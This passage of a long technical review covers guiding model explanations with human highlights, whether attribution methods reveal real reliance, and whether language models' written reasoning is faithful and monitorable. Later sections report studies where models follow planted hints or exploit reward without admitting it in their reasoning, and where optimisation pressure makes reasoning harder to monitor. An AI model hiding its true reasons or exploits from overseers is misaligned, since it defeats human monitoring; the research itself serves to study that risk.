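Plain training on highlights was worse than ordinary BERT on two of the three datasets. The best modified versions beat BERT on all three, though the gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues chose these versions from 72 variants for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI, and picking the best of so many tends to overstate the gains.

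The unselected words stayed visible in all three winning versions. The classifier could still use any part of the text, so the gains do not show that it relied on the highlights. The comparison also did not include the same design trained on random highlights, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the design.

Ignoring the apparently unhelpful highlights made almost no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets by about a point, possibly because the selector then had less training data.

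*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports a broader test of guidance, using attention supervision in the last layer of four language models of similar size on 14 tasks built from six datasets. Guidance improved the average score over three runs in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement was entirely above zero in only 10 of those 27. Five of the 10 involved BERT and none involved GPT-Neo, which processes text from left to right.

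The study's most encouraging result came from testing models on arguments about topics absent from training, which they had to recognise as arguments. Guidance raised BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. On familiar topics, the gain was only 1%. One would expect this if the highlights had discouraged BERT from relying on topic-specific words. But the other three models did slightly worse with guidance on the same unfamiliar topics, so the highlights alone can't explain the gain.

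ModernBERT had an even larger gain, of 22%, on hate speech. It scored only 0.50 without guidance, compared with 0.66 for BERT, so it had more room to improve. The highlights included every word that any annotator had marked. When they included only the words that all annotators had marked, the gain fell to 14%. Three of the four models did better with the more inclusive highlights, which is consistent with the finding that omissions do more harm than additions.

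Sufficiency, the drop in a model's confidence when it receives only the highlighted words, might predict which highlights will help in training. A low score means the highlighted words are nearly enough on their own, and the researchers expected such highlights to help most. Across datasets, they found no significant relationship for any model. The strongest correlation in the expected direction was −0.49, for BERT (p = 0.33). The comparison covered only six datasets, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

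For individual texts, a high sufficiency score tended to go with correct predictions, the opposite of what was expected. This is partly a result of how the score is calculated. The study measured confidence in the correct label, so in a task with two labels, a score above 0.5 is possible only if the model already classifies the full text correctly, and a score below −0.5 only if it classifies it wrongly. The pattern is therefore weak evidence of whether highlights are useful for training. Neither result supports using sufficiency to choose highlights.

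### Controls for a convincing study

A study that credits the human signal should also train the same model on the same examples with several kinds of wrong cues. Random cues that stay fixed can teach false associations, while random cues that change on every pass mainly add noise. For text, a random cue is a random highlight of the same length as the human one. Inverted cues test whether the direction of the guidance matters. Real cues from other images or texts would also be a useful control, because they keep the typical size and position of human marks.

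The VisFIS results show that beating a model trained on bad cues is not enough. The guided model should also beat the best method that needs no human input, such as a general penalty or hiding random parts of the input. Researchers should tune that method as carefully as their own and repeat the training several times.

Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on the training data as well as the test data, since a large drop in training accuracy may mean that the model has merely lost something it learned. Separate results for each type of question would show whether one reversed prior accounts for the gain. Researchers should choose settings without using the out-of-distribution test, as Ying and colleagues did by selecting models on separate in-distribution data.

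The input also has to contain the evidence that the cue marks, and the test has to require the model to use that evidence. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, show that common out-of-distribution tests do not require this. On one such test, based on GQA, the model UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but it did not properly rely on the relevant objects for two thirds of those answers. Higher accuracy on such a test is therefore poor evidence of better grounding.

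They built a stricter test by changing the objects in the model's input. If the answer to a question was "cat", they replaced the cat with another animal, such as a dog or a bird, and left the question unchanged. A model that relied on the wording alone would keep giving the old answer. UpDn scored 16% on this test after ordinary training. After training on inputs with the wrong and missing objects corrected, it scored 64%, and fewer than one in 20 of its correct answers lacked proper grounding. Its accuracy on the original questions rose only from 40% to 42%, so an ordinary test would have missed almost all of the improvement.

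## Does a guided model rely on the features it was taught to highlight?

The loss in explanation regularisation usually depends on one attribution method, and training might change that method's scores without changing which words decide the model's predictions. Earlier studies mostly tested guided models with the same method used to guide them, so they could not detect this.

Ferreira and colleagues guided a classifier with one attribution method and inspected it with several others. If the model really relies more on the highlighted words, the other methods should also show that reliance.

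### Guiding with one method and inspecting with others

The training data were 6,920 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), each about 25 tokens long. SST has a sentiment label for every phrase, and a heuristic converts these labels into highlights. The highlights are approximate because nobody marked which words justify the label of a whole sentence. The researchers used one pre-trained language model, BigBird-RoBERTa, and averaged the results over 15 training runs with different random seeds.

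Like BERT, this model adds a classification token to the text and bases its prediction on that token's final representation. The study compared six attribution methods:

- Top-layer attention is the share of attention that the classification token gives each word in the last layer.
- Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers.
- Input × gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient.
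- ALTI resembles rollout but also considers how much each word's vector contributes to a layer's output.
- DecompX keeps the contributions of different words separate as they pass through the network.
- A second version of DecompX also includes the final classifier.

Only the first three were fast enough to use for guidance. The table shows how well each method's scores agreed with the highlights on held-out SST sentences. Agreement is the probability, in percent, that a random highlighted word scores higher than a random unhighlighted one, so 50 is chance. "Strict" guidance keeps the explanation loss below a low bound.

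| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention guided | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout guided | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Input × gradient guided | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Attention guided, strict | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
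| Rollout guided, strict | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Input × gradient guided, strict | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Ordinary guidance of top-layer attention raised that attention's agreement with the highlights from 35.6 to 78.6, but agreement measured by DecompX rose only from 57.5 to 57.8. A layer-by-layer comparison showed a clear change only in the top layer. Ordinary guidance of rollout or input × gradient scores had little effect even on those scores.

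ALTI is an exception, since its agreement rose from 59.0 to 64.5 when attention was the target. ALTI is computed partly from attention weights, so the rise may partly reflect the change in the top layer itself. When the researchers trained a model on the attention-based explanation loss alone, ALTI's agreement rose to 78.2 while DecompX's fell to 53.0. A method that shares components with the guided method is therefore not a fully independent check.

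Attention guidance slightly improved classification on unfamiliar data. The average F1 score rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on a collection of full-length film reviews, and by less than a point on reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. Part of the gain came from fewer bad training runs. Since DecompX detected no greater reliance on the highlighted words, something else probably caused the improvement.

### How a network can satisfy the loss without changing its evidence

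A network with two attention layers illustrates the problem. Suppose a review contains only *Spielberg* and *witty*, and a person highlights *witty*. As in the toy classifier, one number represents each word, 3 for *Spielberg* and 0.2 for *witty*. The classification token starts at 0, and its final number determines the prediction. At every position, each layer adds an attention-weighted average to the existing number.

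1. In the lower layer, *witty* gives 0.9 of its attention to *Spielberg* and 0.1 to itself. Its number becomes 0.2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.92. The classification token attends only to itself and stays at 0.
2. In the top layer, the classification token gives all its attention to *witty*, so its number becomes 2.92.

The top-layer attention matches the highlight exactly, and the explanation loss is zero. But *Spielberg* contributed 2.7 of the final number, 2.92. Setting the name's number to 0 would lower the final number to 0.22.

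Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to trace such indirect routes. If W is a layer's table of attention weights and I is the identity matrix, which stands for what each position keeps of its own content, rollout replaces W with

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

and multiplies these tables across the layers. This amounts to multiplying the weights along each path from a word to the classification token and adding up the paths. In the example, the top layer gives *witty* a weight of 0.5. In the lower layer, the position of *witty* draws 0.45 from *Spielberg* and 0.55 from itself. Rollout therefore assigns 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 to *Spielberg* and 0.275 to *witty*, with the remaining 0.5 staying at the classification token.

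Rollout shows the route but still ranks *witty* first, because it does not account for the size of the numbers that the weights multiply. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) address this in *DecompX* by passing each word's part of every representation through the network separately. In the example, this gives 2.7 to *Spielberg* and 0.22 to *witty*. They report that DecompX consistently outperformed earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods on standard faithfulness tests.

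Real networks mix words in this way even without guidance. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found strong mixing in BERT, but the original word usually remained the largest single contributor to the representation at its position, so the example is extreme. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that guided models "hide" implausible computations in lower layers. Since this mixing already happens, a model may not need to learn a new way to hide them.

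Brunner and colleagues also prove that attention weights can change without affecting the output. An attention head multiplies its weights by a table with one row per token. The table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed the head's dimension, which is 64 in BERT. So in a text with more than 65 tokens, some changes to the weights cancel out exactly, even if the weights must stay positive and add up to one. This can hardly explain the SST result, because the longest sentences have only about 65 tokens, but it could matter when researchers guide attention on full-length reviews.

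### Guiding the whole network

With strict guidance of top-layer attention, attention's agreement reached 87.6, but DecompX's fell slightly, from 57.5 without guidance to 56.8. Strict guidance of rollout raised agreement for every method, including DecompX, which reached 81.3.

This fits the two-layer example, where training has to weaken the route through the lower layer to reduce the rollout score of *Spielberg*, not just redirect attention at the top. But lower attention doesn't guarantee a smaller contribution. If the lower-layer attention to *Spielberg* fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and the name's number rose from 3 to 27, the name would still contribute 2.7. The rise in DecompX agreement suggests that the trained networks did not rely mainly on this kind of compensation.

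But classification got worse on familiar and unfamiliar data alike:

| Average F1 score | SST test | Full-length film reviews | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention guided | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout guided, strict | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input × gradient guided, strict | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

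Strict guidance with input × gradient was also unstable, and only about one training run in three managed to keep both losses low.

The change in reliance carried over only partly to other texts. Ferreira and colleagues had a language model draft highlights for 50 Yelp reviews and corrected the drafts where necessary. On these reviews, strict guidance of rollout raised DecompX's agreement with the highlights from 60.3 to 67.9, a much smaller increase than on SST. Agreement with highlights also didn't predict which models would classify unfamiliar reviews well.

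The researchers conclude that greater reliance on plausible words does not seem to cause the improvements on unfamiliar data. Their results support this for the models they trained but don't show that relying on good evidence is harmful. The target for rollout divides the total equally among the highlighted words, so training also penalises a model for giving *superb* more weight than *witty*. This arbitrary requirement may cause some of the loss in performance.

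*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* raises another possibility, that guidance can lower scores by steering a model away from shortcuts that worked on a particular dataset. That could explain a decline on SST, but it less easily explains a decline on all four other datasets, unless they contain the same shortcuts.

### What happens to unmarked words

Strict guidance probably removed some useful evidence along with any shortcuts. This is because the loss treats praise that the highlights missed, such as *care*, and words that change the meaning of their neighbours, such as *not*, the same way as a possible shortcut such as *Spielberg*.

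A high agreement score also doesn't rule out heavy reliance on an unmarked word. In the original 17-word film review, the toy classifier gives *Spielberg* a weight of 3 and the three highlighted words weights of 0.1 to 0.3. Each highlighted word outranks 13 of the 14 unmarked words, so the agreement score is 13/14, or about 93 out of 100. That is higher than any score in the SST table, yet deleting *Spielberg* reverses the prediction. The score compares rankings across many pairs of words, so a single unmarked word hardly affects it, even if that word decides the prediction. The increase to 81.3 therefore shows only that highlighted words tended to rank higher.

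### A replication with BERT

The original study used one task and one pre-trained model, and assessed reliance mostly with attribution methods. Ferreira and colleagues checked the faithfulness of these methods with deletion tests, in which ALTI and both versions of DecompX did best. But they ran the tests on models trained without guidance, so a method could be less faithful for the guided models.

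*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic comparison with BERT, using SHAP as the inspector. With all the SST training data, five versions of the explanation loss raised the agreement of top-layer attention from 49 to between 74 and 83, but SHAP's agreement fell slightly, from 64 to between 60 and 62. This is good support for the original result because both the model and the inspector differed from those used originally.

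They also guided attention towards random words, choosing words that people had not highlighted where possible. On SST, the F1 score was 89 without guidance, 91 to 92 with human highlights and 89 to 91 with random words. Across their experiments, random words often helped about as much as human highlights.

To find out why, Herrewijnen and colleagues trained models on randomly shuffled labels, which a model can only memorise. Unguided BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps, but the guided models did not, whether the highlights were human or random. They suggest that guidance often helps by adding noise that makes memorisation harder. This could also explain how Ferreira and colleagues got better results without a visible change in what their models relied on.

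The evidence outside sentiment analysis is weaker. Herrewijnen and colleagues also studied the detection of hate speech and of a writer's stance, but they report the same BERT results for hate speech on familiar data as for SST, apparently by mistake. The stance test had only 21 examples.

### When behaviour changes but the explanation does not

Another of their experiments is more favourable to human guidance. They took 500 film reviews and planted a shortcut in some of them. In the positive ones, they changed full stops and question marks to exclamation marks, and in the negative ones, they changed full stops and exclamation marks to question marks. They then tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the rule reversed.

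When 75% of the training reviews contained the shortcut, unguided BERT scored 0.55 on unaltered reviews. Guidance with human highlights raised this to between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the loss, compared with 0.43 to 0.77 for guidance with random words. But on reviews with reversed punctuation, BERT scored at most 0.01 with any kind of guidance, so it still followed the punctuation almost every time the punctuation contradicted the text. DeBERTa, a related model, improved more on this test. Under one loss, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.37 with human highlights and to 0.20 with random words.

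Human highlights thus changed the model's behaviour, but the SHAP explanations did not reflect the change. One likely reason is the agreement measure. The reviews average 489 tokens, of which 33 are highlighted. If 25 of the 456 unmarked tokens were punctuation marks, moving all of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would raise agreement by only about 5 points out of 100. The model could therefore stop relying on an important shortcut with little effect on the score. For the same reason, the nearly constant DecompX scores in the study by Ferreira and colleagues do not prove that guidance left the model's reliance unchanged.

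Explanations and behaviour can also diverge in image classifiers. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, tested several kinds of guidance on Decoy MNIST, the digit images with a misleading grey patch. They measured accuracy on images with random patch shades and the percentage of the patch that each attribution method marked as important:

| Training | Accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME |
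|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 59.8% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 32.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 21.0% | 33.3% |
| HINT, rewarding Grad-CAM on the digit | 96.6% | 21.9% | 46.8% | 40.3% | 53.8% |

Each penalty cleaned up the maps it targeted more thoroughly than most other maps. Friedrich and colleagues interpret the remaining marks as a sign that the models still predict for the wrong reasons. However, a network trained without any patches also reached 98.8% accuracy, so the network with the gradient penalty can hardly have relied much on the patches. LIME's marks on the patches may be mostly false alarms.

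With HINT, accuracy recovered almost completely even though Grad-CAM, the attribution method being guided, marked more of the patch than before. Disagreement between attribution methods is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the guidance failed to change which features the model relies on.

### Guidance and faithful image maps

A map can also move towards the right part of an image without describing the model any better. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks on brain scans to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image was flipped or cropped (*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*). The share of each map inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18% on average. Scores improved on one faithfulness test, got worse on another and stayed the same on a third.

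The researchers did not use tumour outlines in training, so this is not a direct test of human guidance. They also used only one random seed and one attribution method. Still, earlier work found that tumour type can be predicted from other parts of these scans, so overlap between an attribution map and the tumour is not enough to show that a model relies on the tumour.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *CAMAL*. They used object outlines to raise Grad-CAM scores inside the object and lower them outside it. This brought the maps much closer to the outlines and improved faithfulness by more than 35% compared with guidance from automatically estimated regions. The result concerns Grad-CAM, the kind of map they guided, so it doesn't show whether other explanation methods would give the same result. But it suggests that a guided explanation can become more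 faithful as well as more plausible.

### The guided explanation as evidence

When a model has been trained to make its explanation match human highlights, a good match provides little evidence that the model relies on the highlighted words. Suppose that, before guidance, attention maps match the highlights in 80% of models that rely on those words and 20% of models that don't. A match is then four times as likely if the model relies on them. If guidance raises these figures to 95% and 90%, a match is only about 1.06 times as likely, so it barely helps distinguish the two kinds of model.

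Some researchers present guided attention as the model's explanation. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trains attention to match human highlights, then treats the words with the most attention as the model's rationale. It evaluates faithfulness as well as plausibility.

Inspecting the model with another attribution method is useful if that method works differently and did not influence training or the choice of the final model. Testing the model's behaviour is more direct. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) builds additional test sets that follow the same classification rules as its synthetic training data, and its guided models almost always did best on them. The reversed-punctuation test is a similar check for real reviews, but it can only check for a shortcut that someone has already thought of.

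## Do the written reasons of language models escape these limits?

An attribution method gives each word a single number, but a sentence can describe how words work together, for example that *not* reverses the meaning of *bad*. Language models write such sentences fluently, so their written reasons might seem to avoid the problems of highlights and scores. Suppose a language model labels the invented film review positive and writes "the review praises the script, the cast and the ending". What this text can affect depends on when the model writes it and what happens to it afterwards:

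| Written reason | Effect on the answer | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| After the answer | None, because the answer is already fixed | None, unless someone later trains a model on the text |
| Before the answer | Possible, because the model processes the text before answering | None if training is over, possible if the model writes the text during training |
| In the training data | Possible for later answers by the model trained on it | Yes |

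The premise that rationales come too late to affect learning therefore holds for written reasons unless someone trains a model on them. The premise that rationales are partial can apply in all three cases, because a model can write about the script, the cast and the ending and still base its label on *Spielberg*.

### Can the answer bypass the reasoning?

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working people jot down for a hard maths problem. A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of its input for the next step.

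In the notation of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model M generates reasoning c from the input x, and then an answer y from both:

c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

When a language model reasons before it answers, the answering step receives the whole input as well as the reasoning, unlike the classifier in a select-then-predict model. The word *Spielberg* can therefore affect the label even if the reasoning never mentions it. If the model writes its reason after the answer, it samples y ~ M(· | x) and then c ~ M(· | x, y), so changing the reason could not alter the answer.

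In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by adding mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrasing it. For the film review, a researcher could change "the cast is superb" to "the cast is dreadful" in the reasoning, leave the review unchanged and let the model finish. If the label stays positive, the model did not need the original statement to produce it.

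The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others, and larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. The benefit of writing reasoning did not seem to come only from the extra computation or from information hidden in the exact wording, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered on the tasks where it helped.

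Like deleting words, inserting a mistake makes the text unusual, and the model may correct the mistake using the review. An unchanged label therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the original statement.

Even reasoning written before the answer can come too late to influence it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites two studies from 2026. In one, the reasoning had less and less influence on the answer after the first 70% to 85% of its length. The other examined activations and found that models often settled on an answer early and then kept writing. Text written after that point is much like a reason written after the answer.

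### The hint test

To find out whether a written reason leaves something out, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, so they usually plant a hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, using cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the reasoning did not mention them.

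In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the company Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and that of DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, in four steps:

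1. Run the model on the question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Choose a wrong answer at random, add a hint that points to it and run the model again.
3. Count the hint as influential if the answer has changed and now matches the hint.
4. For these cases only, have another language model judge whether the reasoning openly depends on the hint.

Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question, but answers B when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model's written reasoning for B discusses only chemistry, it leaves out the professor's opinion, which changed the answer.

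Across 10,276 influenced cases, the judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7%, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young also used a second method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as "professor believes", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The two methods often disagreed:

| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, phrases first |
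|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is largest for the professor's belief. The phrase search counts any mention of that belief, while the judge has to decide whether the answer depends on it. The phrase search would count reasoning that begins "the professor believes it is B, but let me check" and then gives only chemical arguments for B, but the judge might not. A mention is therefore weaker evidence than an admission of influence, and a reported percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the counting rule.

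The wording of the hint matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

Step 3 has another weakness, because an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the hint. In a sixth condition, Young moved the target answer to first place without adding any text, and models switched to it 186 times. If unrelated switches were equally common with the hint about an earlier answer, they would make up 29% of that hint's 650 cases, and in those cases there would be no influence from the hint to report. The comparison is rough, because some models may prefer the first option. A control with an irrelevant added sentence would give a better estimate.

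Training seems to matter more than size. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that three reasoning models described the influence of such cues much more reliably than any ordinary model tested. The paper also found evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful. In Young's study, the number of parameters active for each token explained only 7% of the variation between models.

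Longer reasoning wasn't more complete either. GPT-OSS-120B typically wrote 951 tokens of reasoning and had an acknowledgement rate of 84.9%, while OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote 3,818 tokens and had a rate of 56.9%.

### What the answer text leaves out

People who use a reasoning model often see only its final response, which it writes after the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched both texts for words associated with each hint. In 10,506 cases where the models had followed a misleading hint, the words appeared in these places:

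| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and response | 32.4% |
| Response only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models differed greatly. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 responses contained such a word, although 93% of its reasoning texts did. In 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the response.

This is good evidence that the final response alone is a poor record of what influenced an answer. It is weaker evidence for Young's description of models as suppressing what they recognise, because the prompt asked the model to select one answer. A response could be just a letter, which would count as an omission.

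The word search may also exaggerate the difference, although Young calls it conservative because it misses paraphrases. Its keywords include "source", "consistent", "sequence" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up in ordinary scientific reasoning, especially in a text of several thousand tokens. For example, a chain of thought about a DNA sequence could count as acknowledging a hint about the order of the options.

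### Omitting a hint and giving a false reason

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. For example, the hint could change the steps a model writes down, and those steps could then determine the answer. A professor's opinion that the answer is B might lead a model to choose a different chemical formula, from which B follows.

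Researchers could check this by swapping the reasoning between runs. They would take the reasoning from a run with the hint and let the model answer from it without the hint, and then do the reverse. Here are some invented probabilities of the hinted answer:

| Reasoning comes from | Hint absent when answering | Hint present when answering |
|---|---|---|
| A run without the hint | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A run with the hint | 0.8 | 0.9 |

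Changing the reasoning raises the probability by 0.7, while adding the hint raises it by only 0.1, so the hint works almost entirely through the written steps. If the 0.2 and the 0.8 were swapped, the hint would bypass the steps almost entirely, and the steps would have little effect. The ordinary hint test would give the same result for both models, because neither text mentions the hint.

In the first case, the text accurately describes how the model got from the formula to the answer but omits why the model chose that formula. A select-then-predict model has the same gap. So a hint missing from the written reasons is always evidence that they are incomplete, but it does not always show that they are false.

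*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes coverage from faithfulness. It defines coverage as whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its final output, and measures it on difficult tasks that the model solves. On these tasks, a missing step may be a sign that the model did some of the work without writing it down.

Written reasons with good coverage can still leave out something that influenced the answer. Suppose a model finds the correct answer to a chemistry question in a leaked answer key and then writes a complete and valid derivation. A reader would find no gap in the derivation, although the model took its answer from the key. Coverage in this sense is like a human highlight being sufficient for a human reader, because it concerns what is enough to support the answer.

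Reasoning can be misleading even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models on pairs of opposite questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked if one film came out before another and when asked if it came out after, and justify each answer differently. The two answers can't both be right, and neither justification mentions a general tendency to answer yes. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely. Researchers can use this test without guessing which cue influenced the model, but only on questions they can turn into contradictory pairs.

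### Reasoning that a model no longer needs to write

Written reasoning can help detect misbehaviour even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and final outputs alone. But a model that needs to write down less of its reasoning can leave more of it out.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of how easy models are to monitor. One is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and the other is how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training, meaning they were less uncertain about the next token, did better without written reasoning. Some changes in architecture also improved performance without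 written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

OpenAI describes both measures as imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that improving perplexity increases what models can do without written reasoning. The trend already shows in Astra, a released model whose reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to OpenAI's system card (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). In pre-deployment tests, the UK AI Security Institute has also found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder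 to monitor*, 2026).

### Written reasons as training data

Written reasons can affect what a model learns when developers train on them. In an early method, STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes reasoning and an answer for each training question, and the texts that reach the correct answer are kept. For the questions it gets wrong, the model is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on both sets of texts and repeat the procedure. A model can thus learn from reasons it wrote after being given the answer.

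Another method, Distilling Step-by-Step (Hsieh and colleagues, 2023), uses reasons from a large model to train a smaller one. The smaller model learns to predict the label and, as a separate task, to write the reason. Its loss is

L = L_label + λL_reason

where λ sets the weight of the second task. The finished model can give a label without writing any reason.

Better answers after such training don't show that a model uses the reasons it gives. STaR checks only the final answer, so it would keep the reason "the review praises the script, the cast and the ending" even if the model had chosen the label because of the word *Spielberg*. In step-by-step distillation, as in the joint prediction of labels and highlights, the two outputs need not depend on the same words. The reasons may still teach the model useful facts or improve its internal representations. A study could separate these effects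 by training the same model on reasons taken from other questions with the same answer, as studies of highlights do with random highlights.

A reasoning model's stated reasons can leave out information that contributed to its answer. Young describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Someone who saw only a correct solution and plausible reasoning would therefore usually miss the contribution of a helpful hint.

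The Anthropic study also found that reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes made the reasoning modestly more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When such training made models use hints more often to obtain reward, they mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. A model can therefore earn more reward while its written reasons show very little about how it does so.

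Rewarding each correct step instead of only the final answer has improved results in mathematics, but the answer may not depend on a step even if the step is correct. In a stricter design, which Young attributes to Lyu and colleagues, a language model translates a question into a computer program or a set of logical rules. Running the program produces the answer, so the answer depends only on what the model wrote. Young calls this faithful by construction. However, the model processes the whole question when it translates, so it could work out the answer first and then write a program that just prints it. The program would then not explain why the model wrote it. The method also requires a question that can be expressed symbolically, and a film review is hard to express that way.

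### Training the text to be more informative

Developers could instead reward the reasoning text, much as explanation regularisation rewards certain attribution scores. The risk is similar, because the text may improve while the computation behind it stays the same.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that directly optimising a model's written reasoning could make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions, though this could also make the model reason in safer ways. Training the final response to please people may change the reasoning indirectly, because a model usually writes both with many of the same parameters. Indirect pressure could also arise if developers use the reasoning to find and fix training tasks that a model has learned to exploit. Over many training runs, this could favour models whose reasoning does not reveal the exploit.

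*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a different reward. It adds a training stage that favours reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's own output, meaning that the text makes the output easier to predict. The method uses no labels or monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

They tested the training method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative: one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three. In models without such damage, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

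This is encouraging evidence that training can make written reasoning more useful, but the reward does not require a complete account of the input. If the only outputs are "positive" and "negative" and both are equally likely, the reasoning can carry at most one bit of information about the output. The sentence "I will answer positive" carries that whole bit if the model always gives the answer it states. A monitor could then predict the output, but could not determine whether *witty* or *Spielberg* had led to it.

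### Training models to describe their own computations

To train for an accurate account of the input, researchers need to know what the right account is. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained this ground truth from interventions on the model. They distinguish a target model M, which stays fixed, from an explainer, which learns to describe it. If T(M, q) is the measured answer to a question q about the target, the explainer's training minimises the average of

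−log p(T(M, q) | q)

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to that answer. The explainer therefore learns from what happened in the target and not from what people consider a good reason.

One experiment resembled the hint test. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and ran the target, Qwen3-8B, with and without it. The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and if so, to what. The answer changed in about half of the examples, so an explainer couldn't do well by always giving the same reply.

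In a second experiment, the researchers replaced some of the target's internal activations. For "Paris is the capital of", they might insert activations from "Rome is the capital of" and check whether the prediction changed from France to Italy. The explainer had to predict the outcome. Its output counted as an exact match only if it was right about both whether the answer changed and what it became:

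| Explainer | Exact match, hint removed | Exact match, activations replaced |
|---|---|---|
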